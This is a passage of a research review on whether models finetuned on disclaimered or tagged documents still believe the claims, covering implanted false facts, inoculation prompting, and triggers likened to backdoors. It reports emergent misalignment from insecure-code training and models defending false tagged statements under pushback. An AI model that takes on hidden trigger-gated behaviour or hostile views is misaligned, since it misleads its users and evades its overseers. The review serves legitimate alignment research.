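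Their second remedy, CASCADE, shortens the text a model sees during training. They cut the data into overlapping windows of eight lengths, doubling from 8 to 1,024 tokens, and computed the loss on the second half of each window. Every sequence fills at least half of some window, which leaves little format text there for the model to associate with the sequence. One version trains a separate model on each window length and combines their predictions, giving the most confident models the most weight. Another version uses less compute by training a single model on the average of the eight losses.

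Zhou and Zhang also tested that single model without the combination step, giving it the full 1,024 tokens of context, and it still recalled sequences well across formats. Its log-probabilities were about −0.00002 in both directions, hundreds of times closer to zero than after equally long ordinary training. The test text contained as much of the wrong format as before, so short windows must have changed what the weights stored.

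The same remedy would probably make discounting harder. A window that starts halfway through an article about Holloway contains claims but no opening warning, so training on it directly raises the probability the model assigns to those claims without the warning. A developer could cause this by accident when cutting long documents into fixed windows for pretraining, if a warning ends up in one window and its claims in the next.

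Zhou and Zhang also tested whether format affected recall in OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. They removed a fact from a Wikipedia passage, asked the model 100 times to fill the gap, and then repeated the test with the passage rewritten as a bedtime story. Accuracy fell from 78.3 to 28.5 per cent on the occupation of science fiction writer Ted Chiang's father, from 93.3 to 62.0 per cent on a singer's first four albums, and from 48.0 to 25.9 per cent on a composer's birthplace and education.

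These are only three examples, and asking for a bedtime story encourages a model to make things up. In one story, GPT-4o described Chiang's father, a professor of mechanical engineering, as an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The model may have been able to recall his real job and still produced one that suited the story.

### One tag for thousands of facts

Sutradhar and Roger's tagged documents look more like framed articles, because they state meaningful claims in varied words. They had a language model write 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas. They trained their main Qwen3-8B model on nearly 500 documents for each of 1,025 facts. Each document that stated its fact began with a tag. For a separate series of models, they used 100 documents per fact and varied the number of facts from 100 to 10,000.

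They then filled the tag with a false fact that the model had never trained on and asked simple questions about it. By their measure, the original model believed such facts 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. Adding documents about the same facts had much less effect. In a test with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised belief only from 0.28 to 0.32.

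So a model can learn a general rule about a frame, in this case to treat whatever the tag contains as true, and it learns the rule better from more facts. But this doesn't test recall, because the model can only get a held-out fact from the tag itself and would have no basis for asserting the fact once the tag was gone. We therefore can't infer from this result what happens to facts that training has put into the weights.

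The decisive test would be to ask the finished model, without a tag, about facts from its training documents. For example, one document describes how Jupiter's Great Red Spot vanished in 2026, and the test would show whether the model repeats this story when a user asks about Jupiter. Sutradhar and Roger do not clearly report such a test. They did test models without the tag, and found a leak of 0.56 to 0.77 after training on documents alone. But they do not state which facts they used, and they describe their evaluation sets as held out from training.

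The leak was probably measured on facts other than the ones used in training. Sutradhar and Roger report a leak of 0.10 for ordinary SDF, which never uses a tag, and an SDF model should accept its own implanted fact far more often than that. If so, the models trained only on tagged documents had mostly become more likely to accept false claims in general, and the leak would be weak evidence about whether a model would repeat Holloway's biography without the warning.

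Another of Sutradhar and Roger's tests certainly left out the tag, but it measured something broader. They asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. They then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the invented things from the average for the real things. The difference was 0.938 for the original model, 0.620 after ordinary SDF on a single fact (averaged over 25 models) and 0.842 for the tagged model. Ordinary SDF raised the probability of "real" for invented things from 0.01 to 0.34, while tagged training raised it only to 0.12.

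Tagged training harmed this distinction less than ordinary SDF did. The 95 per cent interval for ordinary SDF ends at 0.705, and the one for the tagged model starts at 0.755. The tag may not be the reason, because the tagged model also trained on ordinary instructions that the original model had answered, and on about a thousand facts instead of 10,000 documents about a single fact. Training on the same mixture without the tag would isolate its effect.

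Training with the tag also seems to have changed how the model represents false statements outside it. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a hidden state in the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". For false statements in the system prompt, the original model averaged 1.46 such words inside the tag and 1.74 outside it. After training, the averages fell to almost zero inside the tag and about 0.3 outside it.

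Most of the fall therefore also occurred without the tag. The count can't go below zero, which makes the two falls look more similar than they were. A bare statement in the system prompt is also more like a tagged fact than a plain question is. But the change was clearly not confined to cases with the tag, even though the training data included examples without it.

### Behaviour trained under a prompt

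Studies of behaviour come closer to the missing test, because they often measure a trained trait both with and without the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven finetuning setups from earlier work and added a control that put the same irrelevant prompt, such as a remark that Venus spins clockwise, on every training example. These prompts did not elicit the traits before training, so inoculation cannot explain a trait that disappears without the prompt. The model has probably learned to show the trait only when the prompt is present.

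The results varied widely. Riché and Warncke taught some models pairs of styles, such as answering playfully and in French. An irrelevant training prompt suppressed these styles partly or completely, and both disappeared when the test question had no prefix. The effect was moderate for models trained on bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking or online arguments. In models trained to solve mathematics problems in capitalised Spanish, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better to other questions. One setup gave no clear result. Each data point comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

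When Riché and Warncke replaced one fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, traits depended less on the prompt. The traits they wanted to keep mostly returned, but the unwanted ones often did too. If claims behave like these traits, recall should depend more on a disclaimer with the same wording on every document than on one whose wording varies. The Llama experiments are evidence against this, because belief did not depend on whether the fixed DOCTAG string was present.

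The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found less gating by irrelevant prompts. The researchers trained models on insecure code, which tends to make models express hostile views on unrelated subjects, a problem known as emergent misalignment. Adding a meaningless trigger string to the training prompts did not prevent it. When the training prompts instead included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models showed very little misalignment without that prompt, though they still wrote insecure code.

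The behaviour shown directly in the training examples had carried over, but its wider consequences had not. In the comments on Riché and Warncke's post, one contributor suggests that gating may weaken such downstream effects first. If the same holds for claims, a warning on the Holloway articles might do more to stop a model from reasoning with his biography than from reciting it. This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it by comparing a model's performance on indirect tasks with its answers to direct questions.

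Models learned more reliably to limit a behaviour to one context when the training data showed different behaviour outside it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the request and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and aligned ones otherwise. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the finetuned model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When they added a prompt saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model never used Spanish in tests without the prompt.

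The studies of labelled documents did not include a mixture in which unframed text disagrees with framed text. The mixture of languages resembles that case, but it does not isolate the effect of the disagreement, because the prompt also made the Spanish answers easier to predict.

A gate learned in this way can respond to words other than those used in training. Tan and colleagues brought the misalignment back in one of the inoculated models with a short prompt, not used in training, about the security of its code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares such effects to backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, but describes models picking them up incidentally from the data. It cites an analysis of backdoors that switch a model's language, in which the attention heads that respond to the trigger largely overlap with those that already encode the output language. If disclaimers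 worked similarly, finetuning would only need to connect Holloway's biography to features that already represent fiction.

A trait can be missing for reasons other than a gate. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent in three models with 6.9 billion weights. If a gate fully explained this drop, restoring the prompt should have brought back all the misalignment. Some of the protection remained, so the models had probably never fully learned the trait.

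### Why the results conflict

The experiments in which recall depended on the label differ from those in which the model recalled the content without it in at least four ways: how much the wording varied, whether the content was an exact string or a meaningful claim, how many items the model learned, and whether the data included useful examples without the frame.

| Experiment | Wording of the content | Content | Number of items | Examples without the frame | Result without the frame |
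|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang | Always identical | Random strings | 64 | None of the same sequence | Recall partly lost |
| Slocum and colleagues, disclaimers | Varied | Claims | Usually one | Unrelated web pages | Plausible claims believed |
| Penman, labels | Varied | Claims | One subject per model | Unrelated text in long runs | Claims mostly believed |
| Sutradhar and Roger, full mixture | Varied | Claims | 1,025 | Ordinary instructions | Unclear for training facts |
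| Tan and colleagues, trigger | Varied | Behaviour | One | 6,000 contrasting examples | Behaviour mostly absent |

The best-supported explanation for context-dependent recall is that training also included examples without the frame. Adding such examples apparently removed the leak in the tag experiments at the lowest learning rate, and the trigger experiment by Tan and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. But the random sequences became partly gated even though no example contradicted them after their opening tokens, so contrasting examples may help produce a gate without being necessary. Their effect on documents with disclaimers is still only a prediction.

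In experiments on behaviours, Riché and Warncke found that varying the frame weakened gating. Slocum and colleagues found that varying the content spread a claim to more tasks, but they did not use disclaimers. The random sequences each appeared in thousands of different passages, yet their recall still depended partly on the format those passages shared. This supports the earlier point that variety alone does not explain why claims escape a disclaimer, though no experiment here has varied the wording with a disclaimer in place.

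The difference between strings and claims may matter because a random sequence has a weak cue. Its first few tokens come from a set of eight that all the sequences share, whereas Holloway's full name is distinctive. In the earlier calculation with keys, context makes up a larger share of the key when the cue is weaker, so recall depends more on context. None of these experiments tested this explanation by teaching one model both kinds of content.

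The results also conflict partly because the experiments score recall differently. A model that gets 98.5 per cent of tokens right almost never completes a 260-token sequence, but it would get a ten-token answer entirely right about 86 per cent of the time. The true figure for the short answer might be lower, since format seems to matter most for the first few tokens of a completion. Even so, a judge who looked only for the claim would see little sign that the model's recall depends on context.

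In the experiments with the tag, models trained on more facts learned to rely more on what the tag contains. Training on more facts may also make a model less likely to recall each one without the tag, but this is conjecture. It is plausible because a single gate could control recall of thousands of facts, whereas a gate for Holloway alone would control recall of one. But the toy model suggests that training on many subjects with the same warning would not be enough without some unframed text for contrast.

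Pretraining is a further difference, and it could matter more than any of these, because only the random-sequence models started from nothing.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by training one pretrained model on random strings and invented claims, all under the same disclaimer. The training data would also include contradictions of half the claims, without any disclaimer. Researchers could then measure recall with the method from *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), which compares the probability a model assigns to the rest of a training passage after no context, a relevant document or an irrelevant one. Adding the original disclaimer as a fourth condition would show how much recall of each string or claim depends on its frame.

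## Experiments that teach a model which statements to trust

Nothing in the Holloway articles would teach a model to treat text under a warning differently from other text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) finetuned a model on data that could teach such a difference, because one marker always came before true statements and another always came before false ones. The model then learned slightly less from new statements that carried the second marker.

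In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how strongly a model absorbs later statements, depending on markers of their reliability. Meta-learning normally requires an algorithm designed to improve how a model learns, but the only objective in these experiments was next-token loss.

### Two stages of training

Each statement in the experiment links a meaningless alias to a famous person and starts with a tag, a random six-character string. Two invented examples of tags are "plomza" and "drikev".

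| Stage | Statement | Training questions about the alias |
|---|---|---|
| First | plomza tuv Mozart | Answers fit Mozart |
| First | drikev rok Napoleon | Answers fit somebody else |
| Second | plomza bex Galileo | None |
| Second | drikev lim Kahlo | None |

In the first stage, the model learns from separate documents that tuv was a man born in the 18th century, which agrees with the statement about Mozart. It also learns that rok was, say, a woman who lived in the 20th century, which contradicts the statement about Napoleon. The model can therefore predict the answers better if it believes plomza statements, and worse if it believes drikev statements.

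The second stage has only statements, about new aliases and new people. The researchers then ask what lim did for a living and count the answer as correct if it fits the painter Frida Kahlo. They score answers about bex against Galileo. If the model relied equally on both statements, it would do equally well on both aliases.

The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and data about 4,000 famous people. The data included six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The first stage used each tag for 1,000 people and trained the model on five of the six questions about each person. The second stage used each tag for another 320 people. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, choosing new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people each time.

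After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. When they asked directly for the name behind each alias, the model was less accurate, but the gap between the two tags was considerably wider.

The model's training loss was practically the same for both kinds of statement. It had learned to reproduce "drikev lim Kahlo" and "plomza bex Galileo" equally well, but it used the first less when answering a question without a tag. This is a weak form of discounting, and a direct example of a model predicting two sets of framed documents equally well but believing them to different degrees.

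The model did not fully discount the drikev statements even in the first stage, where the answers contradicted every one of them. On questions left out of training, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false statement than on aliases with no statement. The false statements therefore had some influence, probably because they put the alias next to the wrong name.

### What the marker has to predict

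If a model learns to trust a tag because the tag helps it predict other documents, a less informative tag should have less effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by sometimes putting the tag for true statements on false ones, and vice versa. When both tags introduced true statements half the time, the model treated them alike. The difference in how the model treated them grew as the tags became more reliable, which is what the earlier calculation of mutual information would suggest.

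When the tags were 95 per cent reliable, the model relied more on a false statement with the good tag than on a true statement with the bad one. It did so even though its training data included five answers about each alias that contradicted the false statement.

A second experiment shows that the statements must also add something the model can't easily get elsewhere. The researchers trained a very small transformer from scratch on aliases for whole numbers below 100. Each question listed eight numbers and asked whether the alias's number was among them. The model learned to favour the reliable tag, though the effect was weak, so this learning doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text. With more than the usual 12 questions per alias, accuracy on new questions could easily reach 99 per cent, but true statements then stopped making a difference because the model could work out each number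 from the questions alone.

The effect also depended on word order, which was normally tag, alias, person. When the tag came last, as in "tuv Mozart plomza", the effect disappeared on the direct naming test and weakened on the ordinary questions. This supports the earlier prediction that a disclaimer protects least when it follows the claims. When the person came before the alias, the model mostly failed to learn the link in a usable direction. Language models trained on "A is B" often can't supply A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse.

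The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because the task requires historical knowledge, since a model can't tell that an answer contradicts "rok is Napoleon" unless it knows something about Napoleon. The researchers found the same effect in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B, and a smaller one with questions about films and books. They say they reproduced it in T5-3B, which has a different architecture, but their detailed results give little support for this. In one version accuracy fell during training, and in another the difference between the tags was barely visible.

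The effect also appeared in an image network that learned to match grids of handwritten digits with grids of labels. The effect required at least about 50 pairs of grids and grew with the number of pairs. This suggests that a model learns a general rule about a marker from many separate subjects, and a dataset about Holloway alone has only one.

### Two results that do not fit neatly

In the second stage, the researchers included a third tag that was new to the model. On the direct naming test, the model did better on aliases introduced by this new tag than on those introduced by the reliable one. The researchers could not explain why. When they combined both stages into a single training run, the model did better on aliases introduced by the reliable tag.

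This result counts against the claim that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. It counts less against discounting, which is better tested by comparing the unreliable tag with a neutral one. The unreliable tag did worst of the three on the naming test, so the model had learned to take less from statements that carried it. Teaching a model to distrust a marker may be easier than teaching it to trust a marker more than unfamiliar text.

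The other awkward result comes from an experiment that omitted the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", which the model already understood. The model learned the "is" statements better as judged by the naming tests, but not as judged by questions about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. So the meaning of the negation affected which name the model gave for an alias, but not what it inferred about the alias.

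Without the first stage, the model had no practice in using a statement about an alias to answer questions about a person's life. It may have drawn too few inferences from either kind of statement for a difference to appear. This explanation is simpler than the natural reading, which is that a model needs experience of the marker predicting other documents, as well as knowledge of what the marker means. The researchers mention this test only in a footnote. It would be worth repeating with a first stage that used statements of one kind, all true, to teach the inference without teaching the contrast between the two kinds.

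### How a tag could change what a training step teaches

One of the two mechanisms that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose is gradient alignment. Let $g_D$ be the gradient of the loss on a statement, and $g_Q$ the gradient on a question about the same alias. A small training step on the statement, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the question to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\theta - \eta g_D) \approx \mathcal{L}_Q(\theta) - \eta\, g_Q\cdot g_D$$

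Learning a statement also improves the answer to its question if the gradients for the two point in similar directions, but if they are at right angles, the model can learn the statement without affecting the answer. On this account, the first stage brings the model to a point where the gradients for plomza statements align with those for their questions, and the gradients for drikev statements do not.

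The researchers measured the gradients after the first stage, using statements and questions the model had not yet trained on. The reliable tag produced better alignment, as measured by the inner product in the formula and by cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths. A third measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed either no difference or a difference in the opposite direction, probably because gradients were also longer for statements with the reliable tag.

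These measurements confirm that something about learning had changed before the second stage began. But they are close to a restatement of the effect, because a small training step can improve an answer only if its gradient aligns with the answer's. We still need to explain why the first stage produced the alignment.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training on small batches. Earlier theoretical work found that small-batch training favours weights for which different batches produce similar gradients, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect did shrink with larger batches and practically vanished when a single batch held almost all the data. However, larger batches also lowered accuracy on every kind of question, so the models may just have learned less. In a smaller model, the trend showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size.

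An extension of the earlier toy model shows that alignment could arise without any special tendency of small batches. Suppose the model keeps a vector $m$ for each alias, which starts at zero. The logit for the right person is $-4 + v_t\cdot m$ when the model predicts a statement with tag $t$, and $-4 + v_q\cdot m$ when it answers a question. Training on the statement moves $m$ only in the direction of $v_t$. If training stops when the statement's logit reaches 6, the logit for the question is

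$$z_q = -4 + 10\,s_t, \qquad s_t = \frac{v_q\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert^2}$$

Here $s_t$ is the share of the learning that carries over from the statement to the question. If it is 0.9 for plomza and 0.2 for drikev, the model gives the stated person a probability of 99 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second, although it predicts both statements equally well. In the earlier toy model, which had one subject weight and one frame weight, this share was fixed at one half.

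In this version, training can change the share. During the first stage, the gradient moves $v_q$ towards the plomza tag's vector $v_t$ when an answer agrees with a plomza statement, and away from the drikev tag's vector when an answer contradicts a drikev statement. Both shares carry over to the second stage. Training on labelled articles about Holloway would not change $v_q$, because it includes no plain questions or unlabelled documents to give $v_q$ a gradient.

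### Whether the model looks up the source

The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. On this account, the model stores statements with different tags slightly differently, and in the first stage it learns to retrieve the plomza ones when it answers questions. It stores new plomza statements similarly to the earlier ones, so it retrieves those too. This is compatible with gradient alignment, which is about why training would produce this arrangement.

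In the simplest form of selective retrieval, a model asked about lim would retrieve Kahlo, retrieve the drikev tag attached to the statement, and then withhold the answer. For that to happen, some trace of the tag should be present in the network while it processes the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for such a trace with a linear probe. They recorded the network's activations for questions about aliases from the first stage and trained the probe to identify the tag. With the standard order of tag, alias and person, the probe couldn't identify the tag or even detect whether an alias had appeared in a statement.

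The model discounted drikev statements without any detectable record of which aliases they had introduced, which suggests that it doesn't look up a statement's origin when it answers. The tag also matched the truth of the statement perfectly in this data, so the network was probably not computing whether the alias had a true definition either. The discounting seems to have happened earlier, when the model learned the statement. But a failed linear probe is limited evidence, because the network could hold the information in a form that such a probe can't detect.

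The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, as in "tuv plomza Mozart". The next-token loss probably explains this. In that order the model has to predict the tag from the alias, so training directly builds a link between them. In the standard order the tag comes first, and the model never has to recover it from the alias. An alias can still carry information about its origin in other circumstances, since probes in a later study of training order by Krasheninnikov and colleagues could distinguish early aliases from late ones.

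The models learned to favour the reliable tag in both of these orders, so they didn't need a readable record to do it. Still, the comparison suggests that a warning about Holloway would be better placed straight after his name than at the top of the page. In "Brennan Reeve Holloway, a fictional dentist, opens at eight", the label still precedes the claim, and its position would train the model to associate it with the name. It is uncertain whether the model would then use that association in an answer.

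The researchers considered a refined account in which the model retrieves only what it stored from plomza statements and gets random noise for every other alias. They found this plausible but could not say why a probe would fail to distinguish noise from a stored name. The toy model has the same problem, since its question vector would pick up a strong signal for one tag and a weak one for the other. In an online summary with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov calls the selective retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

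That summary also rejects a more intuitive explanation, that the model simply learns that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't". This would explain how the model reads a tagged statement in its prompt but not why the tag changes what a training step does to the weights. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as an inference that a source is reliable, because its reliability would explain why other documents agree with it. That fairly describes how a sensible reader would use the evidence, but it also doesn't explain the tag's effect on the weight update.

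### Choosing between competing sources

Two other groups have found that models learn which source to follow when sources contradict each other about the same subject. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. The sourced descriptions each named one of two invented publications, TechNews or BusinessNews, which always disagreed about what a chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one publication or the other.

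The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did. When the unsourced descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when three quarters of the descriptions agreed with TechNews, and to 60 per cent when they agreed with each publication equally often. The model had therefore learned a rule from some chatbots and applied it to others.

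The unsourced descriptions serve as unframed documents that confirm one frame and contradict another. The results nearly confirm the earlier prediction that a model could learn a general rule about frames from such data, but the test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried having the model act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described, their early results were inconclusive.

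Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, obtained similar results with Llama 2 7B and 1,000 invented people. They gave each person two incompatible biographies and measured how often the model gave a statement from one a higher probability than the matching statement from the other. In one experiment, each biography began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. Extra biographies that named no source agreed with one group of newspapers more often than with the other. The model learned to prefer that group's claims about new people, and this preference grew as the difference in agreement widened. It also learned a less obvious marker, whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

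Some of the experiments used writing styles the model had learned in pretraining instead of invented markers. With no further evidence about which style was more reliable, the model preferred the newspaper version to the version written like a novel in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. It did so even when the test sentence was written like a novel, so the preference did not come from matching styles.

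That is some evidence that pretraining alone teaches a model to give less weight to fiction. The preference is modest, however, and may instead arise because facts are easier to learn from some styles than others. Li and colleagues made this explanation less likely by adding biographies of other people in a neutral style. The preference disappeared when these biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels.

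Both studies gave the model competing claims. If TechNews and BusinessNews disagree about a chatbot, the model can lower the probability of one answer by raising the probability of the other. The labelled articles about Holloway give only one set of opening hours, so the model would have to reject the only answer it has. The second stage of the study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is closer to the Holloway case, since each new alias had only one definition, and the effect there was small.

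### Why credible sources made little difference in 2025

The primer *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* cites the 2024 study for the claim that a model is more likely to believe an assertion from a reliable source. Stated this generally, the claim is hard to reconcile with Slocum and colleagues' 2025 credibility test, in which belief hardly changed whether the cited sources were well-known, invented or missing altogether.

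Differences in what the marker predicted explain most of the conflict. In all three experiments that taught models about sources, knowing the source helped to predict other documents in the finetuning data. Discounting appeared when earlier data, or other parts of the same data, had made the marker useful for such predictions. In the credibility test, nothing else in the finetuning data depended on whether the cited institutions were right, so any tendency to trust them had to come from pretraining.

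The amount of data probably mattered too. In the second stage, Pythia saw one short statement about each alias, repeated over ten passes, and only partly learned it. The credibility test used so many documents per claim that they could have hidden a small preference for good sources. An experimenter could check this by teaching a model to distrust a tag and then increasing the number of tagged documents about a single claim until the distrust no longer made a difference.

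Several 2026 papers have tried to teach models to weigh sources better, but in these experiments the source is in the prompt. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models and found most unable to tell helpful outside information from harmful. Finetuning on varied examples of user and document assertions improved this ability considerably. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on questions with an annotation beside one of the options. The models followed the annotation more if it had marked the right answer more reliably in training.

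Training a model to accept statements inside a tag can also make it defend them. Under pushback, models that Sutradhar and Roger trained this way stood by a false tagged statement in 47 to 55 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model.

These results show that models learn how far to rely on a marker from its record, but not that the marker changes what training stores. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the difference in a version of their experiment that placed each statement directly before the question. The model learned to use statements with the reliable tag and ignore the others, even for new aliases. It could do this just by reading the tag, but a patient's question about Holloway does not contain one.

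Penman's gradient editors are the closest thing to a deliberate version of implicit meta-learning. Both change what a model learns from a training step. The editors produced far more discounting than the 2024 study did, but Penman's outer training loop directly rewarded the right unframed answers, while the 2024 study used only next-token loss.

A test with real disclaimers could combine the two designs. In the first stage, a model would train on descriptions of several thousand invented people, half of them under a warning that the text is false. It would also train on plain questions and answers that contradict the claims under the warning and confirm the others. In the second stage, the model would train only on articles about Holloway that carry the warning, and the experimenter would ask about his opening hours without it. A control group should get the same first stage with the warnings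 assigned at random, so that they don't predict which claims are contradicted. Some of the second-stage articles should carry a differently worded warning, because the model might have learned to distrust only text that follows the original wording.

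## Evidence from pretraining on mixed sources

If you ask a current language model whether Hogwarts is a real school, it will normally answer that J. K. Rowling invented it for the Harry Potter novels. The model has probably read large parts of those novels in pretraining, and they describe Hogwarts as though it existed. The model therefore seems to have discounted the fiction, which is an obvious objection to the argument from the training objective. If next-token prediction can't teach a model to discount fiction, we would expect models to come out of pretraining believing that Hogwarts exists.

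Pretraining must contain something that finetuning on the Holloway articles lacks. False statements might cluster together in ordinary text, so that a model predicts better by keeping track of them. They might be less consistent than true ones and therefore harder to learn. The model might learn what to expect from a document based on signs of its source. Or it might simply learn that Hogwarts is fictional because many people have written that it is.

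### Why tracking truth can lower the loss

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Somebody who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability, which lowers its loss. The truthful personas that Joshi and colleagues proposed work in a similar way, but they depend on features such as a formal style, whereas here the model can use only the truth of the earlier statement.

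Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether false statements cluster, using about 71,000 event mentions that annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. The mentions came from 2,913 news articles, and about 2.1 per cent were false. Both mentions were false in 0.09 per cent of pairs from the same article, about twice the rate expected by chance.

This is weaker support than it seems, because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A journalist may have truthfully reported that a "false" event did not happen. The result may show only that denials tend to appear together, which they can do in an entirely accurate article.

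If falsehoods do cluster, the gain is easy to calculate. Take sequences such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", in which two subjects are each followed by an attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair loses $-\ln\rho$ on the last word of a true sequence, because it has to keep some probability back for the false ones. It also loses an extra $-\ln(1-\rho)$ on the last word of a false sequence. A model that tracks truth avoids both costs. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving is therefore

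$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is the same expression that gave 0.325 nats for the 900 framed and 100 unframed documents. It equals 0.69 nats if half the sequences are true, 0.056 if 99 per cent are, and zero if all are.

### How a single layer can check a statement against memory

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a transformer small enough to take apart. It has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. In its simplest version, each token attends equally to itself and everything before it, and training changes only one matrix, $W$. Let $e$ stand for a token as input and $u$ for the direction that raises a token's output probability, and let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$. After training, $W$ does roughly the following to a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$:

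$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

All four coefficients are positive, so "France" adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts itself, while "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". If the coefficients are equal, these two contributions cancel. After "France Rome", the contributions do not cancel, because the sum contains France, Italy, Paris and Rome. The squared length of the sum is $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$ greater after a false statement than after a true one.

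The network next applies layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to the same length. Any leftover terms take up part of that length and shrink the prediction of the next attribute. As an illustration that leaves out the effect of word position, suppose there are 20 countries and 20 capitals, every coefficient is 3, and the network multiplies its normalised outputs by 9. After "France Paris Japan", the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of about 99.5 per cent. The false first statement in "France Rome Japan" lowers this to about 38 per cent, and "Paris" gets the same probability.

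Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a solution of this form lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones, and that the probe would fail at the first attribute without the normalisation. A model can therefore develop a representation of truth even if its only information about truth is which words tend to follow which.

But a statement counts as true here if it gives the attribute that most often follows its subject. That is a fair standard for capital cities, because most people who name the capital of France get it right. It fails for Holloway because the only opening hours that ever follow his name are invented, and a network of this kind would classify them as true.

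### Memorising first, separating later

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of the small transformer, using 512 subjects and 99 per cent true sequences, learning had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model memorised the associations. It then predicted the memorised attribute with a probability close to one, even after a false statement. A linear probe could not separate true from false until around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, which was roughly when the model began to lower its confidence after false statements. Transformers with feed-forward layers went through the same phases when trained on short sentences about facts such as where a person works, but each model learned only one type of fact.

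When the second phase began depended on how many sequences were false. With one false sequence in a thousand, the separation still appeared, but later. With none, it did not appear once the model could learn where to attend. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such a model learns to attend only to the current subject, because the earlier pair contains no useful information. This result is close to what the training-objective argument predicts about contrast in the data.

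Two checks on pretrained models give partial support. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about the languages people speak, and it gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. They also took the difference between the model's average internal states for true and false sentences and added it to the states at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context. A probe can read the direction that separates true from false, and this result shows that the direction also affects the model's answers.

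For the second check, the researchers followed Pythia-6.9B through pretraining. At each checkpoint, they measured how many facts the model completed correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false context than after true context, and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) | Probe score (0.5 is guessing) |
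|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap here. By step 3,000 the model had learned only a quarter of the facts, but false context already made its predictions noticeably less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues think this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. The small transformer shows one way a representation of truth can arise, but it may well arise differently in large models.

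### Whether finetuning stops in the first phase

The two phases suggest a possible explanation for the finetuning results. Training on the Holloway articles may end once the model has memorised the biography, and a much longer run might teach it to separate the false from the true. This is conjecture, because Ravfogel and colleagues did not finetune a pretrained model on new claims, and their data contained no frames.

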